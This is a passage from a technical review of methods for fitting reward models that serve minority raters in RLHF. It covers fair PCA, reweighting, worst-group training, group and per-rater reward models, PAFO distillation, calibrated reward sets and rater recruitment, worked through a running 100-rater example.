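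Later methods avoid extra dimensions. Kamani, Haddadpour and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Fair Principal Component Analysis*, use gradient descent at exactly the target rank to look for a point where no small change helps one group without hurting another. Their method's running time grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the original data. The semidefinite program's grows with that number to the power 6.5, which makes it far too slow for 4,096 dimensions.

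A larger fair basis need not contain the smaller one, so a developer who raises K may have to replace functions that already work. *Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (Matakos, Ciaperoni and Mannila, 2025) solves this by choosing fair directions in sequence, each at right angles to the earlier ones. In the 100-rater example, the first direction would mix brevity and sources, and the best second direction would make the basis span both qualities. The largest residual would then be 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.2 from choosing both directions together.

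All these methods except the one-group-per-rater version require the developer to assign raters to groups beforehand. Balancing men against women does not help the sources raters if they are equally common in both groups.

### Giving some raters more weight

Reweighting is simpler. The developer multiplies the minority's share of the penalty by some factor and fits the model as usual. In the 100-rater example, a factor of m raises the tally for sources from 10 to 10m, so sources completely replaces warmth in the basis once m exceeds 2.25. Any smaller factor leaves the basis unchanged. No factor reliably gives the mixture that fair PCA produces.

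Xu and colleagues explain when reweighting and fair PCA give the same solution. They minimise the average squared residual plus λ times the largest group loss, so a larger λ puts more emphasis on the worst-off group. They prove that the solution is ordinary PCA with adjusted group weights, provided the adjusted weights leave a clear gap between the K-th and the next-largest eigenvalue. The example lacks this gap because warmth and sources are tied at the balancing weights.

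A small penalty can behave in two ways. It may do nothing at first, as in the example, where the basis stays the same until λ reaches 0.125 and then jumps to the mixture. Or it may help the worst-off group while barely raising the average residual at first, because the group's loss falls in proportion to λ and the average residual rises only with λ².

A small adjustment to the basis can reduce the minority's squared residual while raising the total only slightly when the value the basis omits occurs together with one it already includes. For the ten raters with the vector (1, 0, 0.5), ordinary PCA already tilts the brevity function slightly towards sources. Tilting it a little further cuts their squared residual by 11% and raises the total by only 2.5%. A 21% cut raises the total by 10%, which is about four times the increase for twice the reduction. A mild adjustment is therefore worthwhile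 for raters who share part of the majority's taste, but raters with entirely separate concerns may need a large one before anything changes.

Worst-group training adjusts the weights automatically. The faster of Samadi and colleagues' two algorithms repeatedly fits ordinary PCA and then raises the weight of the group with the larger loss, usually for 10 to 20 rounds. In 2024, Ramesh and colleagues applied worst-group training to language models with Group Robust Preference Optimization, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The developer must specify the groups in advance, so the method can't protect a group the developer hasn't thought of.

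Zhao and colleagues tested plain reweighting on the two benchmarks with simulated minorities, using P-RLHF as the underlying model. They tried only factors of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which would change nothing in the 100-rater example. In their neural network, even these factors raised the minority's accuracy by about three points on both benchmarks. The majority's accuracy rose by 0.8 points on PersonalLLM and fell by 2.0 on DSP. They also picked the factor that was best for the majority among those that improved fairness, so the results don't show how much a larger factor could help the minority.

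### Searching for the worst-served group

When the minority group is unknown, an algorithm can search for it. *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* (KM and Jain, 2026) describes a search for the split of a dataset into two groups that maximizes the difference between their average losses under a shared PCA. The algorithm starts with two small random sets and adds the remaining people one by one. It then moves individuals between the groups whenever that widens the difference, and stops when no single move helps. Fair PCA can use the resulting groups directly.

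KM and Jain applied this to records of university students. The worse-represented students differed from the rest mainly in institutional and course-related features that they interpret as signs of socioeconomic disadvantage, and less in gender. The algorithm received none of these features as group labels.

The search would be hard to apply to raters because its minimum group size is five times the number of features. With 4,096 reward coefficients, each group would need at least 20,480 raters. Even in the 100-rater example, which has three coefficients, the minimum is 15, so the algorithm would have to group the ten with at least five other people. A developer could lower the minimum, but a smaller group's own best basis would then fit more noise.

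The other problem is that every dataset has a worst division, even a dataset in which raters differ only by chance. Before using the groups, the developer would have to use separate comparisons to check that members of the worse-served group agree with each other, as in the pooling test described earlier. Otherwise fair PCA might drop a function that most raters need and fit people who were guessing instead.

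### Emphasising raters who are hard to fit

Meta Reward Modeling, which Cai and colleagues propose, gives more weight to individual raters whom the model still predicts badly, without using groups. It uses the shared formula with two basis functions and a common set of starting weights. In each round of training, it picks two raters and splits each one's comparisons into 10% for adapting and 90% for checking. It adapts each rater's weights with one small step from the common start, measures the loss on the remaining comparisons, and changes the starting weights and the basis functions to reduce that loss. Training therefore favors a basis and starting weights that can be adapted to a rater with only a few comparisons.

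The emphasis on badly predicted raters comes from multiplying each rater's loss L by

σ((L − τ)/γ),

where τ is a threshold based on the losses in the current batch and γ controls how sharply the weight rises above it. Cai and colleagues set τ at the median and γ at 0.5.

With these settings the emphasis is mild. In the 100-rater example at rank 2, the ten sources raters have a loss of 0.69 per comparison, the same as guessing. The majority's loss is about 0.58 even though the model fits them perfectly, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent choices. The factor is about 0.56 for the ten and 0.50 for the ninety, so each minority rater counts roughly 11% more, but would have to count 125% more to displace warmth.

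Cai and colleagues tested the method on 1,287 PRISM raters and on 40 workers who had judged summaries of Reddit posts. They trained on half the raters, adapted to the other half using a few comparisons, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

| Method, on PRISM | All raters | Worst-predicted 10% of new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9% | 37.9% |
| Without the extra emphasis | 64.5% | 37.2% |
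| Without the learned starting weights | 63.1% | 36.1% |
| One network instead of basis functions | 63.8% | 37.2% |

A single pooled model reached 64.4%, and the full method improved on that by half a percentage point. Cai and colleagues' best figure, 65.3%, also uses a newer pretrained reward model for the embeddings. On the Reddit summaries, with 150 training comparisons per worker, the gain was 1.2 points. All the fitted models scored between 61% and 66% on PRISM, so the formatting error behind LoRe's published accuracy doesn't seem to have affected this test. LoRe reached 63.0%, below the pooled model.

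The extra emphasis raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst-predicted tenth of new raters and by 0.4 points for the worst-predicted tenth of raters in the training data. Both gains are small compared with the variation of about one point between splits. It also isn't clear that these raters have unusual preferences. If the model's true accuracy were 65% for every rater, the worst tenth would average 37% by chance alone with ten test comparisons each, and 43% with 15. Much of this group probably scored low by chance, and changing the basis can't improve accuracy for those raters.

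When Cai and colleagues concentrated on the hardest 10% of raters in each batch instead of the hardest half, accuracy fell both overall and for the hardest raters. They describe hard-to-learn raters as having "unique or inconsistent feedback", which may explain the drop. Carla and a rater who answers at random can both have a high loss, and training harder on random answers doesn't improve the basis.

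The method needs no group labels, so it could in principle help a minority nobody has identified. So far, the evidence supports a small average improvement, most of which comes from the learned starting weights.

### Training specialists and combining them

Zhao and colleagues call their remedy PAFO, for Pareto fairness optimization. A Pareto improvement makes at least one group better off and none worse off, which reweighting doesn't guarantee. PAFO starts with a P-RLHF model trained on everyone's comparisons and uses it as the majority's specialist. It then trains a copy of that model further on only the minority's comparisons to produce the minority's specialist.

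A third model, the student, starts as a copy of the minority specialist and learns from both specialists, a process called distillation. For each comparison in the training data, the specialist for that rater's group supplies a margin, the gap between the chosen and rejected scores, and the student learns to match the probability that the margin implies. The student also keeps learning from the raters' actual choices through the usual penalty. After training, it needs only the rater's identity and some of their past choices, not their group.

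Matching margins gives more weight to comparisons from whichever group the student currently serves badly. Suppose the minority specialist gives a chosen poem a margin of 2 (a probability of 88%), while the student's margin is −1 (27%). In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the comparison has a weight of (0.88 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27), or 0.84, in the update. As the student's margin approaches 2, the weight falls to zero. The analysis assumes that the specialist always favours the chosen response at least as strongly as the student does. This can't hold for every comparison, since the specialists also make mistakes.

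| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF, the starting model | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Reweighting | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| Penalty on differences between raters | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.67% | 74.47% | 82.73% | 49.41% |
| PAFO | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

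PAFO raised accuracy for the minority by nearly five points on both benchmarks without lowering it for the majority. In the job-hunt example from the audit, PAFO scored the poem 0.66 points above the rejected response, which corresponds to a predicted 66% chance that the literary rater would choose the poem.

The minority specialist's larger gains came with lower accuracy for the majority, which fell to chance on DSP. PAFO achieved about 29% of the specialist's gain on PersonalLLM and 37% on DSP. It narrowed the gap between majority and minority from 19 points to 16 on PersonalLLM and from about nine to four on DSP.

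Zhao and colleagues also tested which steps matter. When the student learned only from the majority's specialist, the minority's accuracy stayed within about a point of the starting model's on both benchmarks. When they replaced distillation with further ordinary fine-tuning, the minority's accuracy rose to 73.67% on PersonalLLM but fell to 67.40% on DSP. The group-specific margins clearly made a difference on DSP. The PersonalLLM results are less certain because the minority has only 300 test comparisons there, and PAFO's lead over reweighting is five comparisons.

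Both groups could gain because the neural network had enough capacity to represent both sets of preferences. A linear basis with too few functions cannot represent both. In the 100-rater example at rank 2, the majority's residual is already zero, and any basis that includes some of the sources direction raises it, so no training procedure can improve the fit for the ten without worsening it for the ninety. Distillation can correct a fit that neglects a minority it could have represented, but if the basis lacks a dimension the minority needs, the rank has to be increased.

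PAFO also depends on group labels during training, and these were unusually easy to get in the simulations. On PersonalLLM, Zhao and colleagues assigned them by support rate, and the method worked whether they labelled the lowest 10%, 15% or 20% as the minority. Real raters seldom judge the same pairs, so a developer would have to estimate support rates from much less evidence.

An unidentified minority might not benefit from PAFO. If Carla's label puts her in the majority, the student learns to match the majority specialist's margins on her comparisons. Her choices still count through the usual penalty, but where the specialist disagrees with her, distillation pushes the student toward the response she rejected.

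## Remedies that add group models, individual terms or more raters

PAFO uses its specialists only as a step towards one shared model. A developer could instead keep a separate reward model for each group, add a private term for each rater to the shared basis, or recruit more raters like those the model fits badly. All three remedies need more data than a small shared basis does, and small groups can provide the least.

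### A reward model for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early proposal of this kind. It proves a lower bound on the distance between a pooled reward function and a group's own. The bound grows as the group gets smaller and as its choices become more distinctive.

Their method requires data on which rater made each choice, but not on which group the rater belongs to. The developer picks the number of groups and starts with one reward model per group. The developer then assigns each rater to the model that makes their choices most probable, refits each model to its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until no rater changes models. Next, the developer trains one language model in rounds. Each round treats the group whose reward model gives the current responses the lowest average score as the worst off, and the developer updates the language model to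 try to raise that score.

In a test with 60 simulated raters in two equal groups, the clustering put every rater in the right group after four rounds. A pooled reward model was about 70% accurate for both groups when they were the same size. When one group had ten times as many raters as the other, the model was 72% accurate for the larger group and 42% accurate for the smaller.

The evidence for the final MaxMin language model is weaker. On one pair of groups, its responses beat the starting model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained on the pooled reward from the ten-to-one population won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. But the MaxMin model seems to have learned from equal groups, so the fairer comparison is with pooled training on equal groups, which gave 56.0% and 52.0%. On two other pairs of groups, MaxMin's gains over pooled training on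 equal groups were between 0.8 and 2.9 points. With 50 test prompts, a win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

It is also difficult to decide which group is worst off. Adding ten to every score in one group's reward function changes none of its predictions, but it makes that group look better off, so training would then favour the other group. The developer has to set a common zero, for example by measuring each group's reward relative to the starting model's responses, and also a common scale, which is harder to justify. *MPO* (2025) lists two practical drawbacks: balancing competing objectives makes training unstable, and fitting several reward models before reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation.

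### When a group is too small for its own model

Suppose the ten sources raters from the 100-rater example supply 15 comparisons each. Their own reward model would then have to estimate 4,096 coefficients from 150 comparisons. The simple averaging method used earlier roughly estimates how well this would work, assuming that the raters are consistent and have identical values, and that the embeddings vary equally in every direction.

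| Comparisons from the group | Expected accuracy of its own model |
|---|---|
| 150 | 55% |
| 1,500 | 64% |
| 15,000 | 82% |
| 150,000 | 93% |

If a shared basis of eight functions already contained the group's value, the same 150 comparisons would only have to determine eight weights, and the expected accuracy would be about 91%. This is the best argument that sharing helps minorities, because the functions a small group needs can be learned from other people's data.

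Sharing a basis works only if other people's data supply the right functions. The raters who wanted brevity and, to a lesser extent, sources got 87% accuracy from a basis that left sources out. A model of their own would need more than 33,000 comparisons to match that. For raters who care only about sources, the same basis stays at 50%, and a model of their own does better with even a little data. Sharing reduces variance, the error that comes from estimating too much from too little data, but it adds some bias, which more data doesn't remove.

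*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) applies this idea to MaxMin training. It repeats the earlier film-review experiment with smaller minorities and finds that, with separate reward models, the minority's scores came near the majority's only once the minority reached about 20%. Its alternative uses the shared formula with one weight vector per group instead of per rater, and then trains the language model for the worst-off group as before.

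They simulated two groups on each of two tasks. In the first, a small language model continued film reviews. The majority wanted short text, while the minority gave positive sentiment a weight of 70% and brevity 30%. The second task used school mathematics problems. Both groups gave correctness a weight of 20%, but the majority gave the remaining 80% to brevity and the minority gave it to elaborate, Socratic explanations. The table gives the average score of the trained model's responses by the minority's true standards.

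| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared basis | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the groups' true rewards gave 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, and neither method came close to these upper bounds. Sharing helped most when the minority was small. On mathematics, separate models were better once the minority reached 15%, as one would expect if the group then had enough data of its own and no longer gained from sharing.

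Some results fit that explanation less well. On mathematics, separate models did much worse with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, although they had five times as much data from the minority. The shared model's score also gradually fell as the minority grew, when more data should have helped. The reported margins of error are 0.004 or less, so they probably don't include variation between training runs, and the crossover at 15% could partly be due to chance.

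On reviews with a 1% minority, sharing raised the majority's score from 0.445 to 0.693, a bigger gain than the minority's. The majority supplied 99% of the data, so it was not short of data. A more likely reason for its gain is that, without sharing, MaxMin training optimized a badly estimated minority reward, which helped neither group.

It is also unclear how sharing produced its benefit. The reported results use two basis functions on reviews and 16 on mathematics. With two groups, two functions are enough to give each group its own reward function, so the low rank imposes no constraint and the best joint fit is the same as two separate fits. The benefit presumably came from stopping training before it reached the best fit. The majority's comparisons influence the shared layer most, and after only a few passes through the data the minority's function may still be close to the majority's.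 That would be a form of shrinkage towards the majority, which helps when the minority's own data are too noisy to rely on.

By design, the groups also shared a preference, for brevity on reviews and for correctness on mathematics. The overlap matters on reviews because the majority's reward function alone would predict about 63% of the minority's choices if sentiment and brevity vary independently and by equal amounts. On mathematics, the overlap in correctness is small, and brevity conflicts with elaborate explanation. Neither task includes a minority like the ten sources raters, whose preference is unrelated to anyone else's.

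A third task, on helpful and harmless dialogue, shows the problem with assuming that both groups' scores share a zero point. Mukherjee and colleagues describe the majority as the group with the lower reward because its average score was negative and the minority's was positive. But each group's scores came from a different mix of two pretrained reward models, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, so a negative average doesn't show that the majority was less satisfied.

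### Whose data improve a group's weights

Mukherjee and colleagues also offer a proof that sharing helps. Their Lemma 3.3 concerns the average squared difference between a group's true and fitted score gaps, measured over everyone's comparisons. Apart from a small term for regularisation, it bounds this error for every group by a constant times

(d + log(1/δ)) / N,

where d is the embedding size, δ is the allowed chance of failure and N is the number of comparisons from all groups together. For separate models, the corresponding bound has the group's own number of comparisons, N_u, in place of N. For a 1% minority, sharing would therefore make the bound a hundred times smaller.

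The lemma assumes that every group's true reward function is a mixture of the shared functions, so all residuals are zero. Even then, it can't be right as stated. If a group supplies no comparisons, any weights for that group fit the data equally well, even if the other groups' data determine the basis perfectly. Yet the lemma implies that this group's error shrinks as the other groups answer more questions.

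The proof first bounds a sum in which each group's error is measured on that group's own comparisons. It then replaces this sum with a single group's error measured on everybody's comparisons, which doesn't follow. A group that supplies a share N_u/N of the data has only that weight in the sum, so its own error could be N/N_u times the bound on the sum. Multiplying by N/N_u turns the N in the lemma back into N_u, which removes the hundredfold advantage. The theorem that sharing beats separate models relies on this lemma, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

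A bound that separates the two kinds of data comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, fine-tunes a neural network by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of existing coefficients. In their version, all raters share the first thin matrix and each has their own second one. They don't assume that raters' true reward functions fit this structure. Instead, their theorem includes the cost of a poor fit. It bounds how much of a rater's true reward is lost by training on the fitted one, and up to a constant the bound is the square root of a sum of four terms:

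- the error in the shared matrix, which shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows
- the error in the rater's own matrix, which shrinks only with that rater's comparisons
- a penalty for the shared directions that the rank leaves out, (1/ν)√(Σ_tail/N)
- the rater's own squared residual, b_i, which no amount of data reduces

In this formula, N is the number of raters, Σ_tail is the sum of the squared singular values omitted at the chosen rank, and ν is the square of the smallest singular value kept, divided by N. In the 100-rater example with two functions, Σ_tail/N is 10/100 = 0.1 and ν is 22.5/100 = 0.225. The residual b_i is 0 for the other ninety raters and 1 for the ten sources raters.

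Liu and colleagues also give a bound for the average rater. It omits b_i because the average of b_i over all raters is exactly Σ_tail/N, which the third term can absorb. When ten raters have the largest possible residual, the average over all raters is thus 0.1.

The personal matrix can be much larger than a weight vector. For a 4,096-by-4,096 layer at rank 8, it has 32,768 numbers, as many as the shared table V in the earlier example. That leaves far more room for unusual values, but the second term grows with the matrix. The experiment used the five most active workers who judged summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,373 training comparisons each. The best version was right 74.65% of the time with one language model and 66.93% with another, compared with 73.25% and 66.13% for the best earlier method. Dong and colleagues found that these five people mostly agree with one another, so averages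 over them can't show how the method works for a minority.

### A private term for each rater

A more direct remedy for residuals would keep the shared basis and add a free reward function s_u for each rater, with a penalty on its size:

r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)ᵀ(V w_u + s_u).

The individual deviations in Eldagla and colleagues' model stay inside the reward subspace, whereas s_u can point in any direction in the embedding space. With enough data, s_u could fit Carla's entire residual, even if no other rater cared about sources.

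Enough data could mean thousands of comparisons per rater. Under the same assumptions as in the table above, 15 comparisons would predict a value outside the basis with 51.5% accuracy, barely better than guessing. A thousand comparisons would give 62% and ten thousand 78%. If nearly all the variation lay in 400 dimensions, 15 comparisons would still give only 55%. With so little data, a sensible penalty would keep s_u near zero, so it would have little effect, good or bad.

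A private term therefore mainly helps people who use a system for a long time. The separate models that helped the minority rater in Dong and colleagues' comparison also learned from far more data than a typical rater supplies. A newcomer with an unusual value will probably be helped only if other people share it and the developer finds them.

### Reward functions that reproduce the vote

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, fit a small set of reward functions without identifying raters, and give each function a share of the total weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the functions that score the first higher have a combined weight equal to the fraction of people who prefer it. For example, if 30% of people prefer the first response, the functions that score it higher should have 30% of the weight.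 The developer can train one language model on each function, then show users several answers, let them pick a model, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight.

Halpern and colleagues prove that an average squared error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε functions, regardless of the number of people. The reason is the same as in opinion polling. If one could copy the reward functions of k people chosen at random, the expected squared error on any pair would be at most 1/(4k), so with 25 people it would be at most 0.01.

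But a poll of 25 people has a 78% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population. The omission has little effect on calibration, because leaving out a group with a share p of the population changes the predicted vote by at most p and the squared error by at most p². A squared-error target of 0.01 therefore allows any one group of up to 10% to be left out. As in the sum-of-squares argument, squaring means that ignoring a small group adds little error, but here the group's share is squared rather than the strength of its preferences.

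Halpern and colleagues also want to exclude extreme functions, which might favour behaviour that most people would strongly reject. They give each function a disagreement score, the chance that it contradicts a random person on a random pair of responses. A function is an outlier if its score exceeds β times the lowest possible score plus an allowance for calibration error. They prove that outliers hold at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and that removing them leaves an average squared error of at most (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

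In the 100-rater example, this could exclude all ten raters who care about sources. Giving every rater's true function an equal weight is perfectly calibrated, so ε and the allowance are both zero. The function that contradicts people least is close to plain brevity and has a disagreement score of about 18%. With β = 2, the limit is about 37%. A function based only on sources contradicts the other ninety raters half the time and the ten never, so its score is 45% and all ten count as outliers. Their preferences are unrelated to the majority's rather than opposed to them, but the score doesn't distinguish the two.

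The theorem is also weak where people disagree a lot. In MultiPref, one of the four datasets in the experiments, an average of 63% of annotators chose the more popular response, so even a function that always ranks that response higher contradicts 37% of them. With β = 3, no function can be an outlier, because it would have to contradict more than 111% of people. With β = 2, outliers are possible, but the theorem only limits their weight to 100%.

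To fit the functions, Halpern and colleagues add them one at a time, training each on the gap between the observed vote and the current prediction. Two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible calibration of a single function that always picks one side, and the gains tapered off at around six. That baseline is easy to beat, since even one ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives probabilities and can match a split vote. But it can't supply several different reward functions to train on, and the functions in each set did rank responses differently.

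Those functions may not match any real person's preferences. If a tenth of people dissent on one question and a tenth on another, data without rater identities look the same whether or not they are the same people. Even if the functions are calibrated on pairs of responses, the share that ranks each response first among many may still be wrong. The method can keep disagreement visible, but it can't be used to identify which function represents Carla's preferences.

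### More comparisons or more raters

For a shared basis to include a rare value, people who hold it have to be in the data. Barreto and colleagues analyse how a budget of comparisons is best divided among raters. Let m be the number of raters, n the number of comparisons from each, and g = ln(2/δ). For a given model, with a loss rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the gap between its average loss on the training data and in the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

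(1/3m) [ g + √( g² + 18gm(A/n + B) ) ].

A is the average variance of the loss within one rater's comparisons, and B is the variance between raters in their average loss. Only A is divided by n, so as n grows, A/n vanishes, B remains, and the bound approaches a constant that only more raters can reduce. Here is the result for a 95% guarantee with illustrative values of 0.04 for A and 0.01 for B.

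| Raters | Comparisons from each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |
| 100 | Unlimited | 0.042 |

The first three rows all use 1,000 comparisons. Collecting one from each of 1,000 people gives a tighter bound than collecting unlimited comparisons from 100 people. Barreto and colleagues conclude that the ideal is one comparison from each of as many raters as possible, though they note that this isn't always feasible. In their experiments with simulated raters, accuracy for new people improved with the number of training raters.

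One comparison per person is too few to determine that person's weight vector, and it rules out repeated questions and split-half tests. A developer worried about raters with minority preferences would do better to collect perhaps 15 or 20 comparisons from each of many raters, including a few repeats.

The bound also concerns the population average, in which a group of 1% has only 1% of the weight. It describes how close the training loss is to the true loss, not how low the loss can go. In the 100-rater example, recruiting 900 more people at random multiplies every tally by ten. Warmth then has 225 and sources 100, so a basis with two functions still leaves sources out. More raters make the fit more accurate, but it neglects the same preferences unless the developer also raises the rank.

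At a higher rank, random recruitment helps, but slowly. It takes 299 raters to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of a 1% group, and about 6,250 to have the same chance of including at least 50. At 15 comparisons each, those 6,250 raters make about 94,000 comparisons, of which the group supplies fewer than 1,000. For a 5% group, about 1,250 raters are enough to have the same chance of including at least 50 members.

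It is cheaper for the developer to screen a large pool of people with a few questions and invite those with unusual answers to do the full task. This works only for values the questions cover, and stated values are only a rough guide to people's preferences, as the weak correlations in PRISM showed. A short set of comparisons that differ in many ways, including in whether their sources are good or bad, might screen better than a questionnaire.

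Recruiting a group beyond its natural share also reweights the data, so at a low rank it can move the error to the majority. If the developer later uses the raters to represent the public, for example as a jury, the extra recruits must count for less than they do when fitting the basis, where they count fully.

### Declining to predict

When none of these remedies is possible, a system could at least detect that it fits someone badly and avoid acting on its prediction. Some shared-basis methods already estimate their uncertainty about a rater, but those estimates do not measure how badly the model fits that rater. Tests in which such a method withholds predictions for badly fitted raters are hard to find.

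Shenfeld and colleagues ask each new user about the pair of responses for which predictions vary most across the plausible weights. This is efficient if the user's values lie within the basis. But if two responses differ only in their sources, and sources aren't in the basis, every set of weights predicts a tie. The calculated uncertainty is then zero, so the system won't select that pair, even though Carla's answer would reveal what she wants. Adding some randomly chosen questions would be an easy precaution.

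*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* represents each user as a bell-shaped distribution over positions in a space of preferences. Each further comparison narrows the distribution, whether or not the basis suits the user, so an off-subspace rater who answers many questions gets a confident but wrong estimate. The method derives the user's weights from the squared distances between this distribution and those of the K basis functions, and only the differences between these distances matter. Moving a user's position at right angles to the space that contains the basis adds the same amount to every squared distance, so the weights stay the same. The distances could show that the user is far from every basis function, but the calculation discards this information. During training, the method gives less influence to comparisons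 on which the weighted basis functions disagree. This again measures only disagreement within the basis, and the basis functions don't disagree on a pair that differs only in sources.

Pairwise accuracy is a more direct signal, but a noisy one. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 65% for most raters and 50% for the 5% whose values it doesn't capture, and the developer flags anyone for whom it predicts at most seven of 15 test comparisons correctly. This flags half of the badly fitted raters and 11% of the others. Because the others far outnumber them, only about one in five flagged raters is badly fitted. More comparisons and some repeated questions would help.

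The right response to a flag depends on how the rewards are used. An assistant that serves one person can ask what that person wants, or offer two answers. Falling back on the pooled reward model would defeat the purpose, because that model mostly reflects the majority. In a jury, leaving out badly fitted members would make the remaining votes more accurate, but it would deny a say to the people whom the basis already fails to represent.
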